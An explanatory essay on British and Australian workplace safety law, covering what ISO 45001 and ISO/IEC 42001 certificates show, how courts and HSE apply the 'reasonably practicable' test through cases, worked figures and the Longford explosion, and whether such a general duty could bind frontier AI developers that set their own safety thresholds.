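# Legal safety duties that certification cannot discharge, and whether one could bind AI developers

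## What a certificate attests and what a legal safety duty demands

Organisations that create danger owe legal duties to the people they may hurt. In Britain the broadest comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Negligence law also requires reasonable care, and lets people claim compensation if they are injured by a failure to take it. Most common-law countries have a version of this law. Neither duty depends on whether the organisation holds a safety certificate or how much risk it has decided to accept. These duties now matter to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish documents that set their own triggers for adding safeguards, and some legislatures have begun to enforce those documents.

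In a hypothetical case, a distribution company in England has a loading yard where forklift trucks reverse among visiting lorry drivers. An outside auditor has certified the company's safety management. In its latest risk assessment, the company scored the yard below the level at which its own procedure calls for further action. Then a forklift crushes a visiting driver's foot. The company had not bought barriers costing a few hundred pounds that would have kept drivers out of the reversing area.

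The company's managers can truthfully say that an independent auditor found their system in order and that the yard's score was within limits. How strongly these facts suggest that the company has obeyed the law depends on what the auditor examined and who set the limits.

### How an organisation gets a certificate

A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how safe a given product or activity is. The main one for workplace safety is ISO 45001, *Occupational health and safety management systems*, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2018. That edition is still current. *Revision ISO 45001*, by the certifier DNV, reports that national standards bodies received a draft of the next edition in June 2026 and that publication is likely in the second half of 2027.

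The work begins inside the company, where managers set the scope of the system (the sites and activities it covers) and top management adopts a safety policy. Staff identify hazards and assess the risk from each one against criteria for which risks the company will accept and which it must treat. They choose controls, set objectives and keep records. The company, or someone acting for it, checks the system against the standard in an internal audit. Top management reviews the results and corrects what has gone wrong, and the cycle starts again.

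Certification is a written finding by an outside auditor that the system conforms to the standard. It is optional. ISO lists three other ways to show conformity, and the simplest is for the organisation to declare it. *ISO 45001 Using the new health and safety standard in the workplace*, a guide from the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, describes two audits for employers who want a certificate. At stage 1 the auditor reviews the existing system and reports the gaps. At stage 2, once the employer believes it has closed them, the auditor checks that the system is effective and meets every requirement. The certifier then reviews the auditor's report and, if it finds no anomalies, awards the certificate. Annual visits follow over a three-year cycle.

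*ISO 45001 Certification Audits*, one certifier's outline, has the auditor in the second audit examine samples of the processes and activities within the agreed scope. The auditor may also leave out whole sites. The International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that accredit certifiers, sets the rules for this in *Application of ISO/IEC 17021-1 for the Certification of Occupational Health and Safety* (2023). An accredited certifier may visit a representative selection of sites that carry out the same activities with similar risks, but it should not sample where the activities and risks differ. So if the distribution company runs a dozen similar depots, the auditor may have certified it without visiting that yard.

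Under the same rules, auditors must interview the managers with legal responsibility for safety, the workers' safety representatives, those who monitor employees' health, and both permanent and temporary staff. But IAF reports signs that auditors quite often spend too much time on office-based review, and warns that they may then overlook poor performance.

An accident does not automatically cancel a certificate. The certified company must tell its certifier without delay about any serious incident that involves the regulator. The certifier may then carry out a special audit, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if it can show that the system seriously failed to meet the requirements. A certificate also attests to the system's condition on a particular date. ERM CVS's *ISO 45001 Certification Occupational Health and Safety Management System*, another certifier's page, describes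 it as confirming that the system was working effectively "at the time of audit".

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Nothing in this process supplies a limit for the yard. ISO says that ISO 45001 "does not state specific criteria for OH&S [occupational health and safety] performance". Under the relevant clause, quoted by the training firm Auditor Training Online in *Understanding ISO 45001 Clause 6.1.2.2 Assessment of OHS Risks*, an organisation must define its "methodology(ies) and criteria" for assessing risk so that they are proactive and systematic. The organisation decides where to set the limits. Levels that an organisation chooses for itself are self-set criteria.

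The standard does limit the organisation's choices, however. The organisation must deal with hazards in a fixed order, removing them if possible and relying on protective equipment only as a last resort. A careful auditor who saw drivers and forklifts sharing the same tarmac might well have asked about barriers. The organisation must also commit to obeying the law and have a process for checking that it does. The auditor mainly examines that process. The TUC guide complains that auditors do not check legal compliance themselves but are meant to make sure that the employer does.

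IAF is more positive, calling certification "a proven and efficient tool" for achieving legal compliance. But it concedes that certification "is not a guarantee of legal compliance" and adds that government inspection is no guarantee either. Each side has an interest here, since trade unions opposed the development of ISO 45001 and IAF represents the accreditation business. Their agreement that a certificate does not prove its holder has obeyed the law therefore carries some weight.

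The equivalent for artificial intelligence is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published as *Information technology* (2023). It covers any organisation that provides or uses AI-based products or services. The European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in March 2026, and their members, including Britain's, had until September to make it a national standard.

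The standard treats risk the same way. The organisation must establish "AI risk criteria" that support, among other things, "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". A note to the clause refers the reader elsewhere for help in deciding how much risk the organisation is willing to take. The organisation also sets the boundaries of the management system and decides which requirements of interested parties the system will address. It justifies its choice to include or exclude controls in a "statement of applicability". It must assess the effects of its AI systems on individuals, groups and societies, so it cannot consider only the risks to its own business. But two developers could set quite different limits on acceptable risk and both hold valid certificates.

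National standards bodies warn that meeting a standard does not exempt an organisation from its legal duties. The British edition of the official guide to ISO 45001, BSI's *Occupational health and safety management systems* (2023), states that "Compliance with a British Standard cannot confer immunity from legal obligations." The national foreword to the Irish edition of ISO 45001 itself, NSAI's *Occupational health and safety management systems* (2023), uses almost the same words, stating that conformance does not of itself "confer immunity from legal obligations". These publishers' notices do not bind a court, and they leave open how much a certificate should count as evidence. Britain's safety regulator and the courts have their own views on that question.

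### Three kinds of legal obligation

The legal obligations in question come in three kinds, and they differ in who can enforce them and when.

| Kind of obligation | Who enforces it | When | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal statutory duty, such as the employer's duty under the 1974 Act | A public regulator; in Britain mainly the Health and Safety Executive and local authorities | As soon as people face the risk, whether or not it has hurt anyone | A notice requiring improvement or stopping the work; prosecution and a fine |
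| Negligence | The injured person, or the family after a death | After the harm | Compensation, often from an insurer |
| Specific rule or permit condition | The regulator responsible for the rule or permit | On breach of its terms, harmful or not | A notice, suspension or loss of the permit, and often prosecution |

Under the 1974 Act, an employer must protect other people, such as the visiting driver, as well as its employees from risks that its business creates. The offence is exposing people to risk, so an inspector who walked through the yard a week before the accident could have acted then. In England and Wales, the fine on a convicted company has no upper limit, and courts can imprison individuals for some offences.

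None of that money goes to the driver. The Act rules out civil claims for breach of its general duties, so the driver must claim in negligence to get compensation. The driver has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it fell short of the standard of care (the level of precaution a court requires of a defendant), and that this failure caused the injury. The criminal and civil cases have different parties, rules of proof and purposes, and a company can win one and lose the other.

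Specific rules leave much less room for argument. British regulations on construction work at height, for example, require the top guard-rail to be at least 950 millimetres above the edge, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. A permit condition can be just as exact but binds one named operator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches conditions to each nuclear site licence and can prosecute a licensee that breaks them. If a regulator makes certification a condition of a permit, obtaining the certificate satisfies that condition. It does not satisfy the other two kinds of obligation unless a statute provides that it does.

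### Thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

Frontier AI developers have been more public than most employers about the criteria they set for themselves. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. The first appeared in September 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

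Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the framework requires further safeguards. For example, under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it "can provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, enabling them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the model's assistance is compared with that of tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at this level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. OpenAI has therefore chosen both the level of ability that triggers action and the test for how much action is enough. Developers revise these frameworks, so anyone judging a past decision needs the version in force at the time.

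The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, separates the two choices in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). An "enabling capability threshold" marks the point at which a model could make extreme harm possible without further safeguards. A second threshold governs whether the developer may deploy the model, or train it further, with safeguards in place. Developers also have to choose a baseline for that second judgement. Some measure a model against a fixed point in the past. Others measure only the risk it adds to what is already available, which the Forum acknowledges can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases, each acceptable by itself, add up to a large one. Some frameworks also allow a developer to reconsider its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without comparable protections,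 so the criterion can change even when the danger has not decreased.

A risk threshold, by contrast, is a stated level of acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. An AI equivalent might cap the increase in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage.

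The difference matters because capability is only a proxy for risk. Two models with the same skill in biology can pose very different risks if one company screens its users and the other lets anyone download its model. A risk threshold would reflect this, but applying it requires an estimate of the risk, and Koessler and colleagues judged such estimates for AI still highly unreliable. They also noted that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They recommended setting risk thresholds first, using them to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. When they wrote in mid-2024, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Koessler and colleagues regarded regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set such limits.

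An AI developer could be in the same position as the distribution company. Suppose it tests a model, finds it below the "High" level in its own framework, and releases it without a filter that would have cost little to add. Someone then uses the model to do serious harm. If the only applicable law requires developers to follow their published frameworks, a developer that did so has met its legal duty, because the law requires no more than the developer's own threshold does.

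A general duty, such as the British employer's, is a standing legal obligation to keep risk down that applies alongside any specific rules, codes or certificates. Under such a duty, a court would consider the filter just as it would the barriers in the yard, weighing what the precaution would have cost against the risk it would have removed. Neither the yard's score nor the model's test result can settle that comparison, even if the people who set the thresholds considered the general cost of safeguards.

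## How to work out what is reasonably practicable

The 1974 Act does not define "so far as is reasonably practicable". Judges had already interpreted the phrase in a case about a coal mine, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main safety regulator, has based a procedure for its inspectors on that ruling.

### Who owes the duty, and to whom

Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure "the health, safety and welfare at work of all his employees", so far as is reasonably practicable. It then lists some matters the duty includes, such as machinery, systems of work, the storage of substances, training, supervision and safe ways in and out of the workplace. The list does not limit the duty, so an employer that has dealt with every item can still be in breach because of a danger the list leaves out.

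Section 3 protects people the company does not employ but whom its business may affect, such as the visiting lorry driver, a neighbour or a passer-by. This duty has the same qualification. Some self-employed people also owe it, and section 4 places a related duty on whoever controls premises where other people's staff work.

In a 1993 case about the Science Museum in London, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger rather than actual danger, as HSE notes in its guidance. The museum's cooling towers had contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease, and the prosecution did not have to prove that any passer-by had inhaled them.

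Under section 2 of the Act, most employers have a separate duty to write a safety policy, revise it when necessary and bring it to their employees' notice. They must also consult the workers' safety representatives. Even an excellent policy document satisfies only one subsection, and the company must still comply with the others.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make secure the roof and sides of every "travelling road", an underground passage that miners used. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a legal charity's summary of the leading case, explains that an owner who failed could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid or prevent the breach. Part of a roadway gave way and killed a miner named Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. The Board cited the expense of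 propping every roadway in its mines. In 1949 the Court of Appeal found for the widow, because the Board had to justify leaving that stretch of road unsupported and the cost of supporting all the others did not justify it.

Lawyers still quote Lord Justice Asquith's explanation of "reasonably practicable", which he said is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must make "a computation" that weighs the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence if it shows "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk being insignificant relative to the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

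Asquith also said that the owner must make this calculation "at a point of time anterior to the accident" (quoted in Bampton's 2025 slides for the British Occupational Hygiene Society). A court should therefore judge the decision on what the owner knew or could have found out at the time. Neither an accident nor years without one proves by itself whether the owner weighed things correctly.

An employer may lawfully leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its safety benefit. If the cost only equals the benefit, or is somewhat higher, the employer must still take the precaution.

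### The regulator's procedure

Safety engineers usually talk of reducing a risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats this phrase as interchangeable with the Act's wording, except in formal legal documents. HSE's fuller guidelines for inspectors date from 2001, with minor updates in 2003. HSE is reviewing them and has moved the old text to the National Archives. They remain the most detailed official account of how to apply Edwards, though HSE accepts that the final decision rests with the courts.

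HSE expects an employer to start with the hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, and to consider who could get hurt, including members of the public. An unlikely event such as an earthquake may count if its consequences would be serious enough. The employer then assesses the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the worker most exposed to the hazard, or a child who is always at home in the house nearest the plant. The employer also has to look at the whole system, because a risk can seem small when it is assessed one hazard, month or location at a time.

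Next the employer applies recognised good practice, usually found in approved codes of practice and official guidance. This settles most cases. A familiar hazard can often be controlled in only a few ways, and HSE has already accepted one of them as good enough. Keeping pedestrians away from moving vehicles is long-established practice, so an inspector would hardly need a calculation to conclude that the distribution company should have bought the barriers for its yard.

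However, good practice is limited evidence of what is reasonably practicable. HSE states that following good practice relieves an employer of the need "(but not the legal duty)" to consider risks and costs for itself. The practice has to suit the activity and cover all the risks the activity creates. Even something everyone in an industry does may not be good practice. New technology can also make a higher standard reasonably practicable.

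Applying a practice in the wrong place can also waste a great deal of money. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by an expert taskforce, gives an example from Hitachi GE's application for British approval of a boiling-water reactor design. Some inspectors treated a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, a power station with a fundamentally different design, as good practice for the new reactor. One alternative they proposed needed a 230-metre ramp. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense.

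Once good practice is in place, the employer looks for further measures and compares each one with the present situation or, for a plant not yet built, with an option already known to be reasonably practicable. If several options are reasonably practicable, the employer must choose the one that leaves the least risk. HSE will not accept "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". If the business could not exist without a particular design, the inspector cannot reject that design outright and asks instead how to make it safer, though HSE expects such cases to be rare. An old plant may lawfully remain more dangerous than a new one, since adding a safeguard later can cost more and protect people for fewer years.

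The employer then compares the cost of the measure with the risk. The cost includes buying, running and maintaining the measure, along with any production lost as a direct result. The employer subtracts any savings the measure brings it. It may count the cost of a temporary shutdown, but HSE expects it to keep that cost down, for instance by doing the work during planned maintenance. The test is the same whether or not the employer can afford the measure.

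According to *Ways of Working* (2025), UK government guidance for the nuclear industry, only the risks and sacrifices of the employer's own business count. An employer therefore cannot leave out a precaution because its product benefits society. If a safeguard creates a new risk, the employer has to control that risk as well. In HSE's example, fans fitted to scaffolding protect the public from falling objects but endanger the scaffolders who put them up. The contractor should fit the fans and make the scaffolders' work as safe as is reasonably practicable, unless the danger to the scaffolders would still be greater than the danger to the public.

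Finally, the employer may omit a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE calls this a bias on the side of safety and believes it should grow with the risk. It also wants the judgement to reflect whether an accident could kill many people at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

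### A worked example

Suppose a factory has decided that no worker should face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. On one production line the risk is 5 in 100,000, half that limit, and the existing safeguards follow good practice. An engineer proposes an extra guard that would cost £60,000 over 20 years and halve the risk to the 40 people who work on the line.

The guard would lower each worker's annual risk of death by 2.5 in 100,000. Over 20 years, 40 workers make 800 worker-years, so the guard would avert 800 × 0.000025 = 0.02 deaths. Analysts convert this to money using a value for preventing a death, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If we assume a value of £2.4 million, the benefit is £48,000. The guard costs 1.25 times this benefit.

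An ordinary cost-benefit test, of the kind that some American courts use in negligence cases, would reject the guard. Under the British test the employer has to multiply the benefit by a "disproportion factor" before comparing it with the cost. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft in which the association of British onshore pipeline operators summarised the regulator's view, gives the rule as a formula. A measure is not worth doing if

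cost ÷ benefit > 1 × disproportion factor.

The choice of factor decides the outcome here:

| Disproportion factor | Highest cost the factory must accept | Must it fit the £60,000 guard? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain cost-benefit test) | £48,000 | No |
| 2 | £96,000 | Yes |
| 3 | £144,000 | Yes |
| 10 | £480,000 | Yes |

No statute or court has fixed the factor. HSE has no formula for it and suggests looking at what others have used for similar hazards. UKOPA's checklist mentions factors "upwards of 1", depending on the size of the risk and other things. According to slides from a UKOPA (2006) meeting, the factor is rarely above about 30. Practitioners often repeat figures from evidence to the public inquiry into Sizewell B in the 1980s: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. A factor of 3 is therefore a conventional choice for a factory.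 With that factor, the company must fit the guard even though the line was well within the company's own criterion.

The answer does not depend much on the value placed on preventing a death. With a factor of 3, the company must fit the guard if that value is above £1 million. Counting the injuries the guard would also prevent would strengthen the case.

The estimate of the original risk matters more. If the true figure were below about 2 in 100,000, the same guard at the same price would not be reasonably practicable. An employer that underestimates its risks, deliberately or not, will therefore excuse itself from precautions that the law requires. HSE warns that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely but very harmful events. It argues that using a larger factor for larger risks partly makes up for imprecise figures, and it asks for more rigorous arguments where the initial risk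 is higher. A calculation like this can support a decision, but an inspector may still question any number in it.

### What the tolerability bands do

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets out the regulator's own numerical criteria. It sorts risks into three bands. The top band is unacceptable risks, which the regulator will not normally allow whatever the benefits of the activity. The middle band is tolerable risks, which people put up with for the sake of those benefits. The lowest band is "broadly acceptable" risks. For the public, the upper and lower limits of the tolerable band are the nuclear industry's figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. For workers, the lower limit is the same, but the upper limit is about 1 in 1,000.

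The risk on the factory's line is 5 in 100,000, which is in the tolerable band and one-twentieth of the upper limit for workers. The company must still fit the guard, because a risk in this band is tolerable only if the employer has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. The duty continues even in the lowest band, although inspectors will not usually press for further measures there.

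The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets a "basic safety level" near the top of the tolerable band and a "basic safety objective" near the bottom. When a plant meets the objective, ONR considers further examination of the safety case a poor use of its inspectors' time. However, the UK government's review reports that ONR does not give the operator "the option of stopping at this level". If a higher standard is reasonably practicable, the law requires the operator to meet it. But an operator may be justified in stopping short of the objective if the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit.

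The review argues that this distinction does not hold in practice. ONR's objective for a member of the public living near a nuclear site is a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year, which is the broadly acceptable risk, 1 in a million, divided by the assumed risk of fatal cancer, 5% per sievert. The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. According to the taskforce, both operators and regulators treat the objectives as targets, although ONR's defenders describe them as only a guide to when inspectors should stop. Operators often add a safeguard because they expect that to be easier than arguing with the regulator. The Hitachi GE design gained expensive air filters this way, which reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

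The taskforce was looking for ways to build nuclear plants faster and more cheaply, so it had reason to collect examples of excess. Still, its examples show a real drawback of a duty with no fixed stopping point. It also found that operators can resist excessive precautions. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million on one programme by arguing successfully for less elaborate earthquake protection.

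The taskforce considered but rejected a safe harbour, a fixed level at which the law would treat a risk as low enough. It recommended instead that ministers direct the regulators to presume that broadly acceptable risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), "unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". Such a direction would govern how the regulators use their powers without changing the wording of the 1974 Act, but operators would have much less reason to fear enforcement over broadly acceptable risks.

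### Whether the disproportion must be gross

Some lawyers and safety professionals doubt that the word "gross" belongs in the test. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in SHP, a trade magazine for safety professionals, points out that Edwards was a personal injury claim and came 25 years before the 1974 Act, whose general duties are enforceable only through the criminal courts. A stronger authority for their view is *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about knitting workers whose hearing was damaged by noise. It concerned an older factories statute with similar wording. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a law firm's commentary, reports that Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on words that require the employer "simply to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable".

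That was also a civil case, and HSE's published guidelines kept the test. *Reasonably practicable*, a textbook chapter, confirms that decisions from before 1974 still influence how lawyers read the phrase. An employer that left out a precaution because it cost slightly more than its benefit could cite Lord Mance, but the employer would be taking a risk.

The nuclear taskforce wanted legislation to settle the point. It recommended that the test should be what is "proportionate", taking account of the level of risk among other things. That wording could change the result for the factory, because the company could plausibly argue that spending £60,000 for a benefit of £48,000 is disproportionate, but not that it is grossly disproportionate. Under either wording, the company would still have to compare the cost with the benefit, and its limit of 1 in 10,000 would not exempt it.

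In March 2026 the UK government responded by promising to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, to help employers in the nuclear industry. It planned to consult by the summer and finish by the end of the year, and said it would maintain protection for workers and the public. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations, and that some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. Anyone assessing a nuclear operator should check which definition applied on the date of the decision. Edwards remains the starting point for other employers.

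### The Australian definition and the case against target levels

Australia has put the test into its statute. The model Work Health and Safety Act, which every Australian jurisdiction except Victoria has adopted in some form, defines "reasonably practicable" in section 18. It means what a person was reasonably able to do at the time, weighing all relevant matters. The section lists five of them:

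1. how likely the hazard or risk is to occur;
2. how much harm it might do;
3. what the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways of removing or reducing it;
4. whether those ways are available and suitable;
5. the cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The section puts cost last, "after assessing the extent of the risk" and the available ways of dealing with it, so that a company cannot start with a budget and look for precautions that fit. Because the test includes what the company "ought reasonably to know", it also cannot rely on being unaware of a precaution that is common knowledge in its industry. The definition does not mention a target level of risk.

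Richard Robinson and Gaye Francis, engineers at the Melbourne consultancy R2A, based an argument on that difference in *SFAIRP vs ALARP* (2014), whose title contrasts the initials of the statutory phrase with the engineers' term. They object to a common routine in which engineers estimate a risk, compare it with a target and add controls only until the estimate falls below the target, even if another cheap precaution is available. They read the law as requiring engineers to start with the precautions. For each serious danger, engineers should list everything that could practicably be done, starting with eliminating the danger, and be able to justify whatever they leave out. After a death, the court will hear about the precaution that would have prevented it, and if that precaution was cheap, evidence that the death had been very unlikely is a poor answer.

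Their description of ALARP differs from that of the British regulator, HSE. HSE holds that the two terms call for the same tests, and its procedure also requires the employer to keep looking for further measures. The contrast between the terms is therefore overdrawn as an account of British law, but it is stronger as a criticism of what engineers do with numerical targets. In the factory example, a company that stopped when its estimated risk fell below 1 in 10,000 would never have considered the guard.

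The main reply is that numerical criteria help organisations decide what to do first. A large employer has hundreds of hazards and cannot analyse all of them at once or in the same depth. Without some measure of risk, it might spend months on a trivial danger before addressing a serious one. Regulators have the same problem, which is why ONR uses its objectives to decide where to direct its inspectors. The British test also needs a measure of risk, since nobody can judge whether the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate without some idea of how much it would reduce the risk.

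Robinson and Francis's argument allows this use of numbers. If another line in the factory carried a risk of 4 in 10,000, the company would be right to deal with that one first. It might also wait for the next planned shutdown to fit the £60,000 guard, if stopping production just to fit it would cost too much. But it could not decide against fitting the guard on the grounds that the line needing it had met the company's target.

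## How a certificate counts in a health and safety prosecution

If inspectors prosecuted the distribution company over its loading yard, the prosecutor would first have to prove that the company had exposed the driver to a risk. The company would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Its certificate would hardly affect the prosecutor's case and would be of only limited help to its defence. If the court convicted the company, evidence of good safety management could still lower the fine.

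### What the prosecutor has to prove

The leading case is *R v Chargot*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 2008. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a construction site in 2003 when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw the accident, and investigators never established its precise cause. They found that he had not been wearing a seat belt, that the workers had received no training or helmets, and that nobody had assessed the risks. Two companies and a director were found guilty.

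The Lords rejected the defendants' argument that the prosecutor should have had to prove the particular things they had done wrong. Lord Hope said that sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act require a result from the employer and "not any particular means of achieving it". The prosecutor need only prove that the employer did not achieve the result, and an injury at work will often be proof enough. If nobody has been hurt, the prosecutor must identify the particular risk and bring evidence of it. An inspector who prosecuted the distribution company before the accident would therefore have had more to prove.

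The risk must also be "material", which excludes trivial and fanciful risks. Lord Hope gave the example of a headmaster who was convicted after a pupil lost his footing on a playground step and died. There was no evidence that the school had exposed the pupil to a real risk, and the Court of Appeal set the conviction aside.

Following normal industry practice does little to defeat the prosecutor's case, as the Court of Appeal's decision in *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009) shows. A nine-year-old boy leant through a 160-millimetre gap between an electric gate and its pillar and pressed the exit button on the other side. The gate opened and crushed him. EGS had installed the electrical components. A witness from a large supplier said buttons were commonly put there, and HSE's own specialist agreed that no standard prohibited it. The trial judge stopped this part of the case, partly because he thought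 the risk was unforeseeable.

The Court of Appeal reinstated the charge. The button was within a child's reach and a child had died, so the company had a case to answer. The court did not need to consider whether the company had breached any standard. It also doubted that the common practice extended to gates with such a wide gap. The ruling left a jury to decide whether the company was guilty.

A later decision was slightly more favourable to defendants. According to *Sweet tangerine* (McManus and Balysz, 2011), the Court of Appeal accepted that foreseeability bears on whether a risk exists. But only the general danger, such as a machine crushing a worker, has to be foreseeable, not the chain of events that led to it. The court added that employers must "think deliberately about things which are not obvious". A company therefore cannot prove that a danger was unforeseeable by showing that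 a certified risk assessment missed it.

### What the defendant has to prove

Once the prosecutor has proved exposure to a material risk, section 40 of the Act requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable "to do more than was in fact done". The accused has to show only that this is more likely than not, an easier standard than the prosecutor's, but it must address the precautions it did not take. The distribution company would have to show that spending a few hundred pounds on barriers was grossly disproportionate to the risk they would have removed. A certificate contains no such comparison, and the auditor may never have seen the yard.

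The certificate and the records behind it could still support parts of the defence, by helping to show that the company trained its forklift drivers, maintained the trucks and acted on earlier complaints. An outside auditor's report also makes it easier to believe that staff used the written procedures. But the same records can help the prosecutor. If the company's risk assessment listed reversing forklifts as a danger to visitors, its managers could hardly say they were unaware of it.

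Evidence about a company's safety systems sometimes leads to an acquittal. The Court of Appeal's *Electricity North West Ltd, R v* (2018) concerned John Flowers, a skilled linesman who died in 2013 when he sawed through the belt holding him in place on a wooden pole and fell. He had been clearing ivy. The company's written risk assessment listed three ways to get up a pole, with a mobile platform as the first choice, and linesmen made their own assessment at each site. The jury acquitted the company of failing to assess the risks and of breaching its general duty under section 2. The trial judge thought the failure to plan had not exposed the men to foreseeable harm, because they could have fetched a platform from the yard or borrowed one from the tree cutters working nearby.

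The jury nevertheless convicted the company under a specific regulation requiring employers to plan work at height properly. Nobody had arranged for the linesmen to have a platform when they needed it. The company argued on appeal that it could not be guilty of poor planning if there had been no foreseeable risk. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the duty to plan is strict. The company's risk assessment procedure was a defence to the charge about risk assessment, but not to the charge of failing to plan the work.

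### Approved codes and voluntary standards

Some documents have a fixed legal effect in a prosecution, including codes of practice that HSE approves under section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* to give practical guidance on the law. HSE can approve all or part of a code that another body wrote. Before approving a code, it must consult other government bodies where appropriate and get the consent of the Secretary of State, a government minister.

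Under section 17, also in Part I of the Act, departing from an approved code is not an offence in itself. But if the prosecutor proves that the defendant departed from a provision relevant to a point the prosecution has to establish, the court must treat that point as proved unless it is satisfied that the defendant complied with the law in some other way. Section 40 shifts the burden only on what was practicable or reasonably practicable, whereas an approved code can also help the prosecutor prove the rest of the case.

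According to HSE (2024), an employer that follows an approved code will be doing enough to comply with the law on the "specific matters" the code covers. Following the code gives the employer no protection on other matters.

ISO 45001 does not have this status. Howes Percival, a law firm, explains that standards generally have no legal effect unless a statute or regulation requires their use. A court can hear evidence that a company met or fell short of the standard, but that evidence does not shift the burden of proof.

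| Document | If the employer followed it | If the employer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code of practice | It has done enough on the matters the code covers | It must show that it complied with the law in another way |
| Ordinary HSE guidance | It will normally have done enough | It may use other methods, though inspectors may refer to the guidance |
| ISO 45001 | This may help to show compliance | The burden of proof stays where it was |

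HSE's *ISO 45001 health and safety management standard* says that adopting the standard may help an organisation to demonstrate compliance, and that in some respects the standard goes beyond what the law requires. But inspectors will continue to use "a wide range of evidence and observations", not just an organisation's claim to meet the standard. An organisation that brings in outside auditors or advisers remains legally responsible for controlling its risks. HSE also suggests that customers ask whether a supplier needs a certificate or could show its competence another way.

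### The Longford gas plant explosion

An Australian case shows that a company with an elaborate safety management system can still break the law. On 25 September 1998, an explosion at Esso Australia's gas plant in Longford, Victoria, killed two workers and injured eight. It cut off gas to more than a million customers for about two weeks.

Esso, a subsidiary of the American oil company Exxon, used its parent's Operations Integrity Management System, which covered areas including risk assessment, training and maintenance. Esso had no OHSAS 18001 certificate because that standard, the forerunner of ISO 45001, did not appear until 1999. But a team from Exxon had assessed the system about six months before the explosion and reached broadly favourable conclusions.

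On the day of the accident, pumps that circulated warm oil through part of the plant stopped working, and a large metal vessel became so cold that its steel became brittle. When workers restarted the pumps, warm oil flowed into the vessel and it fractured, releasing a cloud of hydrocarbon vapour. The vapour drifted towards heaters with open flames about 170 metres away and caught fire.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported in 1999. Esso had tried to put much of the blame on its operators, but the Commission concluded that Esso had failed to train them to understand the danger of letting warm oil into a very cold vessel. The Commission also found the management system's manuals so repetitive and badly written that managers and operators had trouble understanding them.

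A 1994 Esso risk assessment concentrated on equipment failure and operator error, according to a Commission finding quoted by WSWS (1999), a socialist news site hostile to the company. The assessors did not use scenarios such as "low temperatures" and "no flow". In 1998, a loss of flow led to low temperatures and then to the explosion. Esso had also planned a hazard and operability study of the oldest gas plant, where the accident happened, but never carried it out. In such a study, engineers go through a plant section by section and ask what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or the temperature fell. A draft of Esso's internal accident report called the lack of a detailed study "a contributing factor", but the final report left this out.

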